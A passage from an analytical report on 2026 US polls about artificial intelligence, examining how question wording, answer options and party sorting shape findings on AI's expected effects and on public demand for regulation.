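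| Poll | Middle answer | Positive | Middle | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | Equally positive and negative | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| APPC, spring | Equally positive and negative | 17% | 32% | 42% |
| Economist/YouGov, early March | Equally positive and negative | 16% | 27% | 47% |
| YouGov, March 31–April 2 | Neither positive nor negative | 31% | 17% | 46% |

The negative share is similar in all four, but the positive share nearly doubles when the middle answer is "neither." This is probably because many people expect AI to do a good deal of both good and harm. They would choose "equally positive and negative" if it were offered, but "neither positive nor negative" would mean that AI hardly matters, so those who lean toward hope choose "somewhat positive" instead.

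Differences in the polls' answer labels could also contribute, but they are unlikely to be the main cause. The early March poll used "mostly" and "entirely," which are stronger than "somewhat" and "very," but Pew and APPC used the milder labels and got the same low positive share.

The share of people expecting harm, 42 percent in APPC's survey, would probably have been about the same with either middle answer, but the share expecting good, 17 percent, could have been closer to 30. APPC's ratio of more than two pessimists to every optimist therefore depends partly on the answers offered, although pessimists still led by 15 points in the poll most favorable to AI.

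### "My life" and "the country"

The Economist/YouGov poll of late May appears to show a large difference between what people expect from AI for themselves and for the U.S. economy. Thirty-seven percent expected AI to affect them personally in a positive way, 35 percent expected a negative effect, and 22 percent were not sure. For the economy, 17 percent expected a positive effect and 41 percent a negative one.

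The comparison is unfair, however, because only the economy question had a middle answer, "equally positive and negative," which 22 percent chose. YouGov also did not ask the personal question of some people who expected AI to have no impact on their lives. The gap could come from the questions' subjects, the answer options or both.

YouGov's poll of March 31 to April 2 allows a cleaner test, because it used the same answers for society and for people's own lives:

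| Expected effects | On society | On your own life |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 31% | 31% |
| Neither | 17% | 28% |
| Negative | 46% | 28% |
| Not sure | 8% | 12% |

The net rating depends on the subject, moving from −15 for society to +3 for people's own lives. The middle answer does not explain this difference, because the personal result was almost even both with "neither" available (31 to 28) and without a middle answer in May (37 to 35).

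The positive share is the same in both columns, but fewer people expected harm to their own lives than to society. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found something similar when it asked only about benefits. About 25 percent of Americans thought AI would be very or extremely beneficial for society, and about 25 percent thought so for themselves. In Pew's February survey, by contrast, people were more positive and less negative about AI's effect on themselves than on society.

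People expect less personal harm partly because they expect AI to affect them less in general. In the same YouGov poll, 61 percent thought AI would affect society "a lot," but only 19 percent thought it would affect their own lives that much. People may also think they are less vulnerable than others. In a British study by King's College London, 60 percent thought AI had harmed other people's ability to think, while 27 percent thought it had harmed their own. These answers can't both be accurate for the same public unless people see harm in others that those others don't notice in themselves.

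Asking about personal effects does not always produce an even split. Pew's February respondents leaned negative about AI's effects on themselves as well as on society. In a March survey for Quinnipiac University Poll, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do harm in their daily lives, while 34 percent expected it to do good. Both polls used random samples, whereas YouGov (2026) draws its respondents from an opt-in panel. Panelists who spend a lot of time online may benefit more from AI themselves. But YouGov's early March sample was no more hopeful about society than Pew's, so any such bias would have to affect mainly the answers to personal questions.

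The ONS, the United Kingdom's statistics office, found that 36 percent of adults agreed that AI would benefit them and 27 percent disagreed. But when asked about AI in general, 38 percent thought it brought more risks than benefits, 13 percent thought the reverse, and 43 percent chose "equal benefits and risks." As in the Economist/YouGov poll, the two questions differed in both subject and answer options, and the result went from mildly positive to clearly negative.

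### Do negative views win however pollsters ask?

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and concluded that the overall picture was consistent despite their different wording. Max Roser, who published the comparison in Our World in Data on November 16, used Pew's June question, APPC's summer forecast and three others:

- The Bentley-Gallup survey of 3,270 adults in May found that 39 percent thought AI did more harm than good and 9 percent more good than harm. The other 52 percent thought it did equal amounts of both.
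- Quinnipiac's March telephone survey of 1,397 adults produced the 55 to 34 percent result on daily life.
- Ipsos asked 2,545 adults in October, for ABC News and the Washington Post, whether AI was good or bad for society. Seventeen percent chose "extremely bad" and 2 percent "extremely good."

Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, but by very different margins. Concerned people outnumbered excited ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey, while the ratio was a little over two to one in APPC's and 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's, where 89 percent chose one side or the other. Roser notes that when a survey offers a middle answer, many people choose it and fewer give a positive one.

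None of the five surveys asked for a favorable or unfavorable opinion. Navigator did, and its result of 46 percent favorable and 45 percent unfavorable is only weak evidence of a real tie, though it looks like a counterexample to Roser's conclusion. With 1,000 interviews, the margin of error on the difference between the two shares is about 6 points even before weighting, so either side could be ahead. The previous month's result, 42 percent favorable and 51 percent unfavorable, fits Roser's conclusion well. The 10-point swing in net favorability between the two months is only slightly larger than chance could produce. Navigator attributes it to fast-moving opinion, but some of it may be noise.

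The sample may also have made opinion of AI look more favorable than it is among all adults. Adults who are not registered to vote tend to be younger and poorer than registered voters, and both young and lower-income people were relatively pessimistic in Pew's February survey.

Still, other polls have come close to Navigator's even split. An earlier Navigator Research poll found 49 percent favorable to AI. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks*, from May 2026, found that 35 percent agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks and 37 percent disagreed. In June 2025, Verasight's *Americans are split on AI's growing role in society* found 36 percent optimistic and 34 percent pessimistic. Verasight's *Americans are more concerned than optimistic about AI's impact*, from December 2025, found 59 percent more concerned and 35 percent more optimistic, but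 that question was about "America's future" and had no neutral answer.

Roser deliberately excluded opt-in polls and considered only surveys with random samples. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 percent when Pew asked a random sample. Verasight falls between the two because it recruits some of its panel at random and some through online advertising or similar targeting. Roser's caution is reasonable, but it leaves him with five surveys that do not fully support his title. They show that Americans lean negative when asked about harm, concern or the effect on society, but not that more Americans dislike AI than like it. The available polls on that question are close to even.

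### What people have in mind when they hear "AI"

A more basic objection is that these polls may not all be about the same thing, because people think of different technologies when they hear "AI". Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, asked people what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. According to Pew Research Center, 29 percent named chatbots, 8 percent robots or science fiction, 7 percent images and videos, 6 percent generative AI or large language models (the technology behind chatbots), and 3 percent search engines.

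Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, found evidence that differences like these affect people's opinions. On October 30, 2025, the firm asked 500 adults whether "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks," a question it took from Ipsos. Fifty percent agreed and 20 percent disagreed, a much more favorable result than any in Roser's comparison. An AI interviewer then asked respondents what they had been thinking of.

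Most respondents had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, and others of virtual assistants, fitness trackers or medical tools. But the larger division was between people who considered only AI's effects on individuals and the 36 percent who also considered its effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance. Those who considered only individuals agreed that AI had more benefits, by 62 percent to 10 percent, while those who also considered society disagreed, by 39 percent to 31 percent.

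The study was small, with only about 180 people in the second group, and Second Raven has an interest in promoting interviews of this kind. A bigger problem is that people explained their answers after giving them, so someone who already disliked AI might have mentioned job losses to justify a negative answer. So the study cannot show that thinking about society made people more negative. But its result is consistent with YouGov's, in which the same people expected more harm to society than to themselves.

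The objection is most damaging to questions that mention only AI. In Navigator's poll, people with a favorable opinion may have been rating a chatbot that helps with emails, while those with an unfavorable opinion may have been rating the industry. APPC's question is less open to this objection because it specified the impact "on the U.S." over ten years, which directed everyone's attention to the country. But it did not specify which AI, so the 42 percent combines answers from people with many different pictures of the technology. This is also why the same public could be so hopeful about medical research and so gloomy about privacy.

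APPC's headline finding therefore holds as a forecast about society, but it is a poor guide to what people think of the AI products they use. What respondents picture when asked about AI could also change. In the weeks before Navigator's October survey, President Trump signed an executive order officially renaming AI "Super Intelligence," although 59 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about it. If pollsters adopt the new name, more people may think of science fiction and fewer of chatbots, and the results could shift even if nobody's opinion of either has changed.

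## What it means to say government has done too little

In both waves SSRS asked people to judge how much the government had done to regulate AI: too little, too much or about the right amount. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports these results:

| Answer | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Too little | 65% | 68% |
| About the right amount | 26% | 22% |
| Too much | 8% | 8% |
| Not sure | 1% | 1% |

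About eight times as many people said "too little" as "too much" in each wave. The small rise in "too little" by summer could be due to chance.

*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 76 percent of 2,980 Americans polled by the University of Southern California in October thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, 8 points more than in APPC's summer survey. That difference is probably too large to be sampling error. Support for regulation may have grown after warnings about rogue AI agents, which the Quinnipiac University Poll gave as the background to its September survey. But the USC and APPC surveys used different panels, and that alone can shift a result by several points.

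Almost everyone in APPC's survey gave an answer when asked whether the government had regulated AI enough. In spring only 1 percent were not sure, compared with 9 percent on the question about AI's impact on the country. The share was also 1 percent among people who had not used AI in the past month, more than half of whom had heard little or nothing about it. SSRS may not have shown respondents a "not sure" choice on the regulation question. Either way, some of them must have judged the government's record without knowing much about it.

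### An answer that names no rule

A person says government has done "too little" when they want more regulation than they think exists. SSRS asked how these two amounts compare, but not how much regulation people wanted or how much they thought there was.

People with very different views can therefore give the same answer. One may believe that AI is completely unregulated and would be satisfied with labels on fake videos. Another may know the law in detail and want the government to license every powerful model. A third may say "too little" because Congress has not passed a light national law that overrides stricter state ones. "About the right amount" is just as ambiguous, since someone could choose it because they approve of light regulation or because they wrongly assume that strict rules are already in place.

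The question also refers only to "the government," so a Californian could have been thinking of the federal government, the state government or both. And people may disagree about what counts as regulating AI. Laws against fraud, defamation and discrimination already cover people who use AI, but few respondents would have had them in mind.

The 65 percent figure could therefore change even if nobody's wishes did. If Congress passed a strict law, some people would presumably stop saying "too little" because they had got what they wanted.

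### What governments had done by the spring, and by the autumn

The federal government had imposed few rules on AI companies by the time of the spring wave. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) from early June lists President Trump's main steps on AI, and several of them removed rules or discouraged new ones:

- On returning to office in January 2025, he eliminated the Biden administration's AI policies.
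- In July 2025, he released an AI Action Plan that called for removing burdensome regulations. He also signed an order against the federal government's use of ideologically biased AI models, which limits what agencies can use but not what companies can build.
- In December 2025, he signed an order meant to protect AI companies from the cost of complying with varying state laws.
- In March 2026, the month the spring wave ended, he presented a framework for national legislation, which only Congress could turn into law.

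States had been more active. California, for example, had passed a law on disclosing the data that developers use to train generative AI. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that defends state AI laws, also counted state spending on AI, including at least $2.5 million that Wyoming, Iowa and Florida each approved for AI-related education. This spending is not regulation, but a respondent who had heard about it might have thought the state was doing something about AI.

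The next federal step came in early June, about two weeks before the summer wave, when Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary framework with the developers of the most advanced models. It would give the government early access to those models for cybersecurity work. The order also called for a classified process for companies to measure their models' hacking abilities. According to the White House, the order does not authorize a mandatory license or approval for releasing a model. The text in the Federal Register (2026) commits the government to "working collaboratively with the private sector." Officials finished the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that they had not made it public.

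Technology executives agreed to a safety accord on September 29, the date of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the renaming of AI. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

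By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). But the administration's own measures left compliance up to the companies, so someone who wanted binding federal rules had as much reason to say "too little" in October as in March.

### Pessimists supply only about half of the 65 percent

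The spring topline from the Annenberg Public Policy Center shows that people want more regulation only partly because they expect AI to do harm. It divides respondents by the impact they expected AI to have on the country. The last column multiplies each group's share of the public by the percentage of the group who said "too little," which gives the group's contribution to the 65 percent.

| Expected impact on the U.S. | Share of public | Too little | About right | Too much | Points contributed |
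|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 7% | 43% | 53% | 4% | 3 |
| Somewhat positive | 11% | 47% | 46% | 8% | 5 |
| Equally positive and negative | 32% | 57% | 36% | 6% | 18 |
| Somewhat negative | 20% | 79% | 14% | 6% | 16 |
| Very negative | 22% | 83% | 5% | 12% | 18 |
| Not sure | 9% | – | – | – | about 5 |

The topline omits people who were not sure about AI's impact, so their 5 points come from subtracting the other groups' points from 65.

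The more harm people expected, the more likely they were to say "too little." But of the 65 percent who gave that answer, the two pessimistic groups made up only 34 points. The other 31 points came from people who expected a mixed or good effect or did not know what to expect. If pessimists had been no more likely to say "too little" than people who expected equal good and harm, the total would have been about 55 percent, still a majority.

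APPC said in its May press release that the "very positive" group was the only one in which a majority chose "about the right amount." But that group had only 84 people, and the gap between the 53 percent who chose that answer and the 43 percent who thought the government had done too little is well within sampling error. The safer conclusion is that optimists were about evenly divided on whether the government had done enough.

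The results by age also show that expecting harm is different from wanting regulation. In spring, people 65 and over were the least pessimistic about AI's effect on the country, but 73 percent of them said government had done too little. People aged 30 to 49 were much more pessimistic, but only 57 percent said the same. That 16-point gap is larger than chance would explain, though it had shrunk to 6 points by summer.

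The link between pessimism and answering "too little" does not show which causes the other. Some people may want rules because they expect harm, while others may expect harm because they think nobody is making rules.

The most pessimistic group also had the largest share saying the government had done "too much," at 12 percent. With 292 people in the group, the difference from the other groups is on the edge of what chance could produce. If the difference is real, the people who answered "too much" may distrust the government as much as they distrust AI.

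### Who should take the lead

In spring, SSRS also asked whether the federal government or state governments "should take the lead" on regulating AI. Fifty-two percent chose the federal government and 15 percent the states, while 33 percent were not sure. Among people with an opinion, nearly four in five chose the federal government. But given the margin of error, support for federal leadership among all respondents could be slightly under half.

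People who used AI less were less certain who should lead. Forty-two percent of those who had not used it in the past month were unsure, compared with 28 percent of the most frequent users. By contrast, only 1 percent of respondents were unsure whether the government had done too little. This suggests that many people want more regulation but have not thought about where it should come from.

Congress has been arguing about a related question, which is whether federal law should override, or preempt, state AI laws. The proposals differ in what they would put in place of those laws:

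- A letter from a coalition of organizations, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), asked Congress in January to suspend certain state AI laws for a limited time while it developed a national framework. It argued that businesses need a single, predictable standard and that differing state rules threaten national security.
- A House proposal from members of both parties would write existing federal programs into law and override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.
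- A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The 52 percent figure does not show that most Americans support preemption, though supporters of preemption might cite it. The federal government can take the lead by setting a minimum standard and letting states go further. The Institute for Family Studies praises a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn for leaving states free to pass stronger protections for children and consumers. Someone who supports that bill and someone who wants to abolish every state AI law could both have chosen "the federal government."

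A 2025 poll by the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov asked directly about preemption. The institute reports that voters opposed adding it to the annual defense bill by three to one. The Senate had rejected a similar provision 99 to 1 that summer. But the institute campaigns against preemption, and some respondents may have objected more to passing it through a defense bill than to preemption itself.

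A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, conducted May 15 to 18, suggests that many people want both the federal and state governments involved. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 51 percent thought the federal government should have "a great deal" of responsibility for AI regulation, and 39 percent thought the same of state governments. In APPC's survey, far fewer people, 15 percent, wanted states to lead. The polls sampled different populations, but the difference is most likely because Fox News let people give responsibility to more than one institution.

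The 52 percent is therefore fair evidence that few people want to leave AI to the states alone. It does not show whether they want Congress to stop states from acting. For that, a pollster would have to ask whether a state should be able to keep a stricter rule once a national one exists, and whether the answer depends on how strict the national rule is.

### Which rules people want

Polls that ask about a specific rule or goal give a better idea of what people who say "too little" might want. Three polls from the autumn of 2026 did this in different ways.

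In a September Quinnipiac poll of adults nationwide, 86 percent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," and 9 percent opposed it. Ninety-one percent thought it was important for the United States to establish "guardrails" for AI, including 74 percent who thought it very important. The second result is less informative because "guardrails" could mean almost anything.

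Quinnipiac also offered respondents four views on how fast U.S. companies should develop AI. Although 86 percent supported safety standards, only 30 percent chose the most restrictive option, which was to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Another 47 percent wanted companies to slow down.

The Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked how important several goals were for the U.S. government. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults thought it "extremely" or "very" important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also said so of reducing environmental harm and growing the economy. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

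People who share these goals can still disagree about the rules. Protecting workers could mean retraining, a tax on automation or a ban on certain layoffs. The order of the goals is more informative than the percentages, because people could call every goal important. Even so, the share who called human control important was about 30 points higher than the share for innovation.

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October survey of registered voters in which 66 percent wanted more regulation of AI and 12 percent wanted less. Among frequent users, 62 percent wanted more, as did 57 percent of people who said they loved the technology. The survey question still names no rule, but it asks what people want next instead of how they judge what the government has done. Its result was almost the same as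 APPC's, so most people who answer "too little" probably do want more regulation.

Wanting more regulation doesn't mean trusting the government to do it. Navigator asked people to pick the three institutions they most trusted to regulate AI:

| Most trusted to regulate AI | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
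| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organization, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

The preference for independent experts fits the strong support for independent standards in Quinnipiac's poll. It is harder to reconcile with the Fox News result that 54 percent of voters thought the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation. Slightly fewer thought the federal government should. But people can hold a company responsible for safety without trusting it, and 74 percent of those in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

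### Support when pollsters mention a cost

Most of these questions are easy to say yes to. Few people would tell an interviewer that they oppose safety standards or human control, and the questions do not usually mention that a law could raise prices, delay useful products or help foreign competitors. According to this objection, the polls measure approval of attractive goals, and the answers would be quite different if people had to give something up.

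Pollsters tried to include a trade-off in two of the polls already discussed. Quinnipiac asked about safety standards that would slow AI development, and 86 percent still supported them. Fox News asked voters which regulations should take priority, and 80 percent chose protecting public interests, while 19 percent chose promoting innovation.

Neither question is a demanding test. In the Associated Press poll, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, so most people would see a slowdown as a benefit of the standards. The Fox News question sets innovation against "public interests," which the public should want almost by definition. Some people would reject the choice because they think innovation is in the public interest. A harder question would involve giving up something most people value. For example, 57 percent of people in APPC's spring wave expected AI to be good for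 medical research, so a pollster could ask whether they would accept safety tests that delayed new treatments by a year.

The choice did divide people by age, however. Protecting the public came first for 66 percent of voters under 30, compared with 88 percent of those 65 and over. Young adults were the most pessimistic group in APPC's survey, so one might have expected them to favor protection more than older people did.

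The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland has run a more thorough test. Its surveys give people background information and arguments from both sides before asking them to decide. Experts from each side review the material for accuracy and balance. The program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full questionnaire for a survey of 1,202 adults from July 30 to August 7, 2025.

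One proposal would require new AI programs to pass a test before anyone could use them for decisions that significantly affect people, such as whether to approve a loan, hire an applicant or cover a medical treatment. The government, or an independent tester it had verified, would check whether the program followed regulations, protected data and avoided unintended bias. Respondents read and rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternating order. The table summarizes the arguments in that order.

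| Argument | Side | Very convincing | Very or somewhat convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent mass harm in advance, as it does with drugs | For | 39% | 83% |
| Trying to foresee every harm would slow innovation and raise prices | Against | 20% | 60% |
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat their competitors | For | 40% | 84% |
| Industry can set standards and run tests faster than government | Against | 22% | 64% |
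| AI errors have already done serious harm, such as false fraud accusations | For | 47% | 84% |
| Existing law already makes companies liable for harm | Against | 20% | 62% |
| Companies have used AI to harm customers for profit | For | 45% | 82% |
| Companies that harm customers will lose them, so the market will fix problems | Against | 19% | 59% |
| Many AI programs treat some groups worse than others | For | 33% | 77% |
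| Officials would put their own political bias into the tests | Against | 25% | 69% |

After reading all ten arguments, 79 percent favored the proposal and 20 percent opposed it. Majorities had found every opposing argument at least somewhat convincing, including the one about higher prices and lost benefits, but far fewer people had found them *very* convincing. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the program's director, Steven Kull, as saying that Americans are wary of government regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI.

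The ratings also show how readily people agree with whatever they read. Eighty-four percent were convinced that companies cut corners on safety, and 64 percent were convinced that industry could handle testing better than government, so at least 48 percent found both opposing arguments convincing. This supports part of the objection, because a pollster who presented only one of those arguments could report a large majority for either side.

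Some of the support for testing was also lukewarm. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable," 70 percent rated the proposal 6 or higher. So at least 9 of the 79 percentage points of support came from people who rated it no better than tolerable.

The questionnaire may have helped the supporters. Their arguments always came first and had better stories. One described people losing wages and homes after a program wrongly accused them of fraud, while the opposing arguments were mostly about general principles. The introduction also compared testing AI with testing new drugs, which the opponents then had to rebut. The survey also used opt-in panels, unlike APPC's. Comparing the results with those of people who had not read the arguments would show how much the arguments changed people's answers.

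But none of this seems large enough to turn 79 percent into a minority, and the result has been stable. Support for the same kind of testing was 81 percent in the program's 2024 survey and 78 percent in a survey of 2,509 adults from February 11 to 26, 2026, partly in the same weeks as APPC's spring wave. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports support for several other measures in the 2026 survey:

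| Proposal | Favor |
|---|---|
| Labels on all publicly shared deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) | 86% |
| A ban on deepfakes in political campaign advertisements | 82% |
| A new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce regulation | 80% |
| A treaty banning weapons that can fire without a human command | 79% |
| Government tests before programs make important decisions about people | 78% |
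| An international treaty to regulate large-scale AI | 77% |
| Government audits of programs already making such decisions | 74% |

A larger share of people supported a new agency (80 percent) than said in APPC's survey that the government had done too little (65 percent). If both surveys represent the public well, at least 15 percent of Americans would support a new AI agency without saying that the government has done too little. Some of them may have first considered such an agency when the survey described one, and others may have agreed because the proposal sounded reasonable.

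These polls provide the strongest evidence of support for rules on particular uses of AI, such as hiring decisions and campaign videos. Support for testing a loan program is little evidence of whether people would want a government license for the next general-purpose chatbot, or how much they would pay for it.

### Whether the questions were built to get this answer

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes a more serious accusation in *Polling as Propaganda*. It argues that a Blue Rose Research survey, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, was a Democratic messaging exercise presented as a study of public opinion. Its main evidence is the survey's last slide, which identifies the language about AI that "increases support for Democrats."

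ITIF also objects to the survey's questions. One made people choose between helping workers, even if that reduced technology companies' profits, and giving those companies incentives, even if they profited "while eliminating jobs." ITIF calls this a false choice because technology that raises productivity can also benefit workers. In another question, 64 percent agreed with a description of an economy "already rigged for the elite." The survey also tested an advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, a figure ITIF says has no credible basis.

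ITIF's complaint about emphasis is weaker. ITIF thinks Blue Rose should have led with its finding that 44 percent of Americans were optimistic about AI's future and 41 percent pessimistic, instead of its finding that 69 percent thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful. Both results are real, but they concern different subjects, and ITIF's preferred headline suits its position. In 2023 ITIF published a comment urging the Biden administration to avoid precautionary rules for AI, and the Maryland questionnaire cites that comment as a source for its arguments against testing.

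Campaigns can legitimately test messages, and doing so does not make every number in a poll wrong. Navigator also publishes advice on political messages, yet its finding of 66 percent support for more regulation is close to the figure from APPC, which publishes no such advice with its survey. It is misleading, however, to present people's response to a persuasive message as the opinion they held before hearing it.

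APPC's question has none of the features that ITIF criticizes. Respondents can choose an answer in either direction or a middle one. The wording includes no blame, no reason to regulate and no conflict between workers and companies. Of the polls discussed here, the Fox News poll comes closest to what ITIF criticizes, because it has respondents choose between public interests and innovation.

The order of the questions could still have influenced APPC's respondents. In the topline, the regulation question follows questions about AI's effects on the country and on specific areas of life. If SSRS asked them in that order, people had just been thinking about mental health and electricity bills when they judged the government, which may have made more of them say "too little." The areas covered in the summer survey were more alarming and included jobs, privacy and children's safety, but the share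 saying "too little" rose by only 2.5 points, within sampling error. Any effect of question order was therefore probably small, though only an experiment that randomly varied the order could measure it.

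## Agreement between the parties and its limits

In its May press release, the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that a "bipartisan majority" thought government had done too little to regulate AI. Shawn Patterson Jr., a research analyst at the center, said the demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue." These statements could mean that most Democrats and most Republicans want more regulation, or that the parties' supporters hardly differ.

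Whether a law has majority support in both parties is a separate question from whether the parties are polarized over it. If 95 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans wanted a law, it would have a majority in both parties, but the parties would be 40 points apart. Polarization refers to that distance, whichever side of 50 percent each party is on.

The table gives APPC's party figures for its two main questions. The spring answers appear twice because APPC sorted the same people into parties differently in May and August.

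| Answer and group | Spring, sorted in May | Spring, re-sorted in August | Summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little regulation: Democrats | 77% | 77% | 80% |
| Too little regulation: independents | 72% | 61% | 61% |
| Too little regulation: Republicans | 53% | 53% | 58% |
| Negative effect on the U.S.: Democrats | 47% | 45% | 41% |
| Negative effect on the U.S.: independents | 52% | 42% | 46% |
| Negative effect on the U.S.: Republicans | 35% | 38% | 36% |

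### Was there a Republican majority?

The Democratic majority is clear, but the Republican one was uncertain in spring. The 53 percent figure came from 519 people, with a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so the true figure could have been from 47 to 59 percent. If Republicans had been evenly divided, a sample of that size would still have shown 53 percent or more about one time in seven.

The summer result is much firmer. Fifty-eight percent of 515 Republicans said "too little," and if the party were evenly divided, a sample of that size would produce a figure that high only a few times in a thousand. The 5-point rise from the spring is within sampling error, so it does not show that Republicans changed their minds. The spring sample may just have come out a little low.

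Even in spring, "too little" was clearly the most common Republican answer. Thirty-nine percent of Republicans chose "about the right amount" and 7 percent "too much."

### The independents, sorted twice

APPC's May figure for independents, 72 percent, came from only 115 people, which gives a range of about 61 to 83 percent. When APPC changed which of the spring respondents it counted as independents, the figure fell to 61 percent of 162 people, based on the same answers.

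The May tables left 50 of the 1,330 respondents out of all three party groups. In the August topline, the Annenberg Public Policy Center counted people who had not stated a party as independents, which accounts for most of the group's growth. Seventy percent of this larger group had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 82 percent of the original 115 independents.

Some people must also have moved between the other groups. The share of Republicans expecting AI to harm the country rose from 35 to 38 percent when APPC re-sorted respondents, and a net loss of nine people could hardly explain that rise. APPC does not report how many people it moved. It calls the new variable "pidlean_stable," which suggests that it wanted to keep each person in the same party group across both waves. That would be a sensible precaution, because otherwise a party's figure could change between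 waves just because its membership had changed.

The re-sorted figure is better to quote because it is based on more people and uses the same definition as the summer wave. It still has a range of about 51 to 71 percent. Most independents probably think government has done too little, but their answers were almost the same as Democrats' in the May figures and are closer to Republicans' in the August version.

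In May, Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm the country, a difference too large to be chance. The re-sorting also narrowed this gap, to 7 points, and in summer it was 5. Neither of the smaller gaps is clearly larger than sampling error, so the parties may be close in what they expect AI to do to the country overall.

### Where the 24 points come from

Democrats and Republicans differ considerably on regulation. In spring, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to say there is "too little", under both ways of sorting respondents by party. In summer, they were 22 points more likely. The margin of error on each gap is about 7 points.

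Almost all of the difference between the parties is in how many people were satisfied with the amount of regulation. In spring, 39 percent of Republicans and 14 percent of Democrats thought it was about right. Few people in either party thought the government had gone too far (9 percent of Democrats and 7 percent of Republicans).

Republicans may be more satisfied because they want lighter rules than Democrats do, or because they are reluctant to criticize the government while a Republican is president. APPC's question can't distinguish between these explanations.

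The parties differ much less when a question asks what people want without mentioning the government's record. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults from July 5 to August 1, 2026, which partly overlapped with APPC's summer wave. Sixty-two percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans thought AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, a gap of 5 points, compared with 22 in APPC's survey. Among all adults, 59 percent thought so, and 25 percent preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

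The Rutgers sample is weaker than APPC's. A market research company filled quotas from people who take surveys online, and the researchers did not list party or past vote among the traits they weighted by. Some people in such samples click through without reading, and random answers make any two groups look more alike. But random answers cannot fully explain the agreement between the parties, because the parties differed by 12 points on another AI question in the same survey.

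*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar result. Among 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States, political ideology did not shape support for regulating AI, but seeing AI as a high risk did. However, this result combines all seven countries, so opinion in any one of them could still be divided, and it concerns ideology, which is not the same as party.

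Loyalty to a Republican government does not fully explain the difference between the parties either, because a 22-point gap also appears on a question that does not mention the government. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports results from an Associated Press and NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from September 24 to 28. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

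In the same poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. But Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental harm, while Republicans put more on economic growth and competing with countries like China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

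Answers to APPC's questions about particular areas fit this pattern fairly well. In the August topline, Democrats were 21 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm the environment and 15 points more likely to expect it to harm the economy. The gap was 9 points on privacy, 9 on children's safety online and 4 on medical research. People seem to apply their existing party views when AI touches an old dispute, such as the one over the environment, and to divide much less on other issues.

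Democrats and Republicans both wanted workers protected, but Democrats were more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Sixty-six percent of Democrats expected AI to be bad for employment, compared with 50 percent of Republicans. Among people with jobs, half of Democrats and about a third of Republicans worried that they would lose work to AI.

### Harris and Trump on eight issues

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's main evidence that AI is less polarized than other issues comes from a hypothetical question. In spring, SSRS asked people whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have done a better or worse job on each of eight issues if she were president instead of Donald Trump. People could answer much better, slightly better, about the same, slightly worse or much worse. The table uses the center's spring topline and ranks the issues by the gap between the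 parties.

| Issue | Democrats saying "better" | Republicans saying "better" | Gap | "About the same," everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping middle-class families | 88% | 9% | 79 | 12% |
| Health care | 88% | 12% | 76 | 12% |
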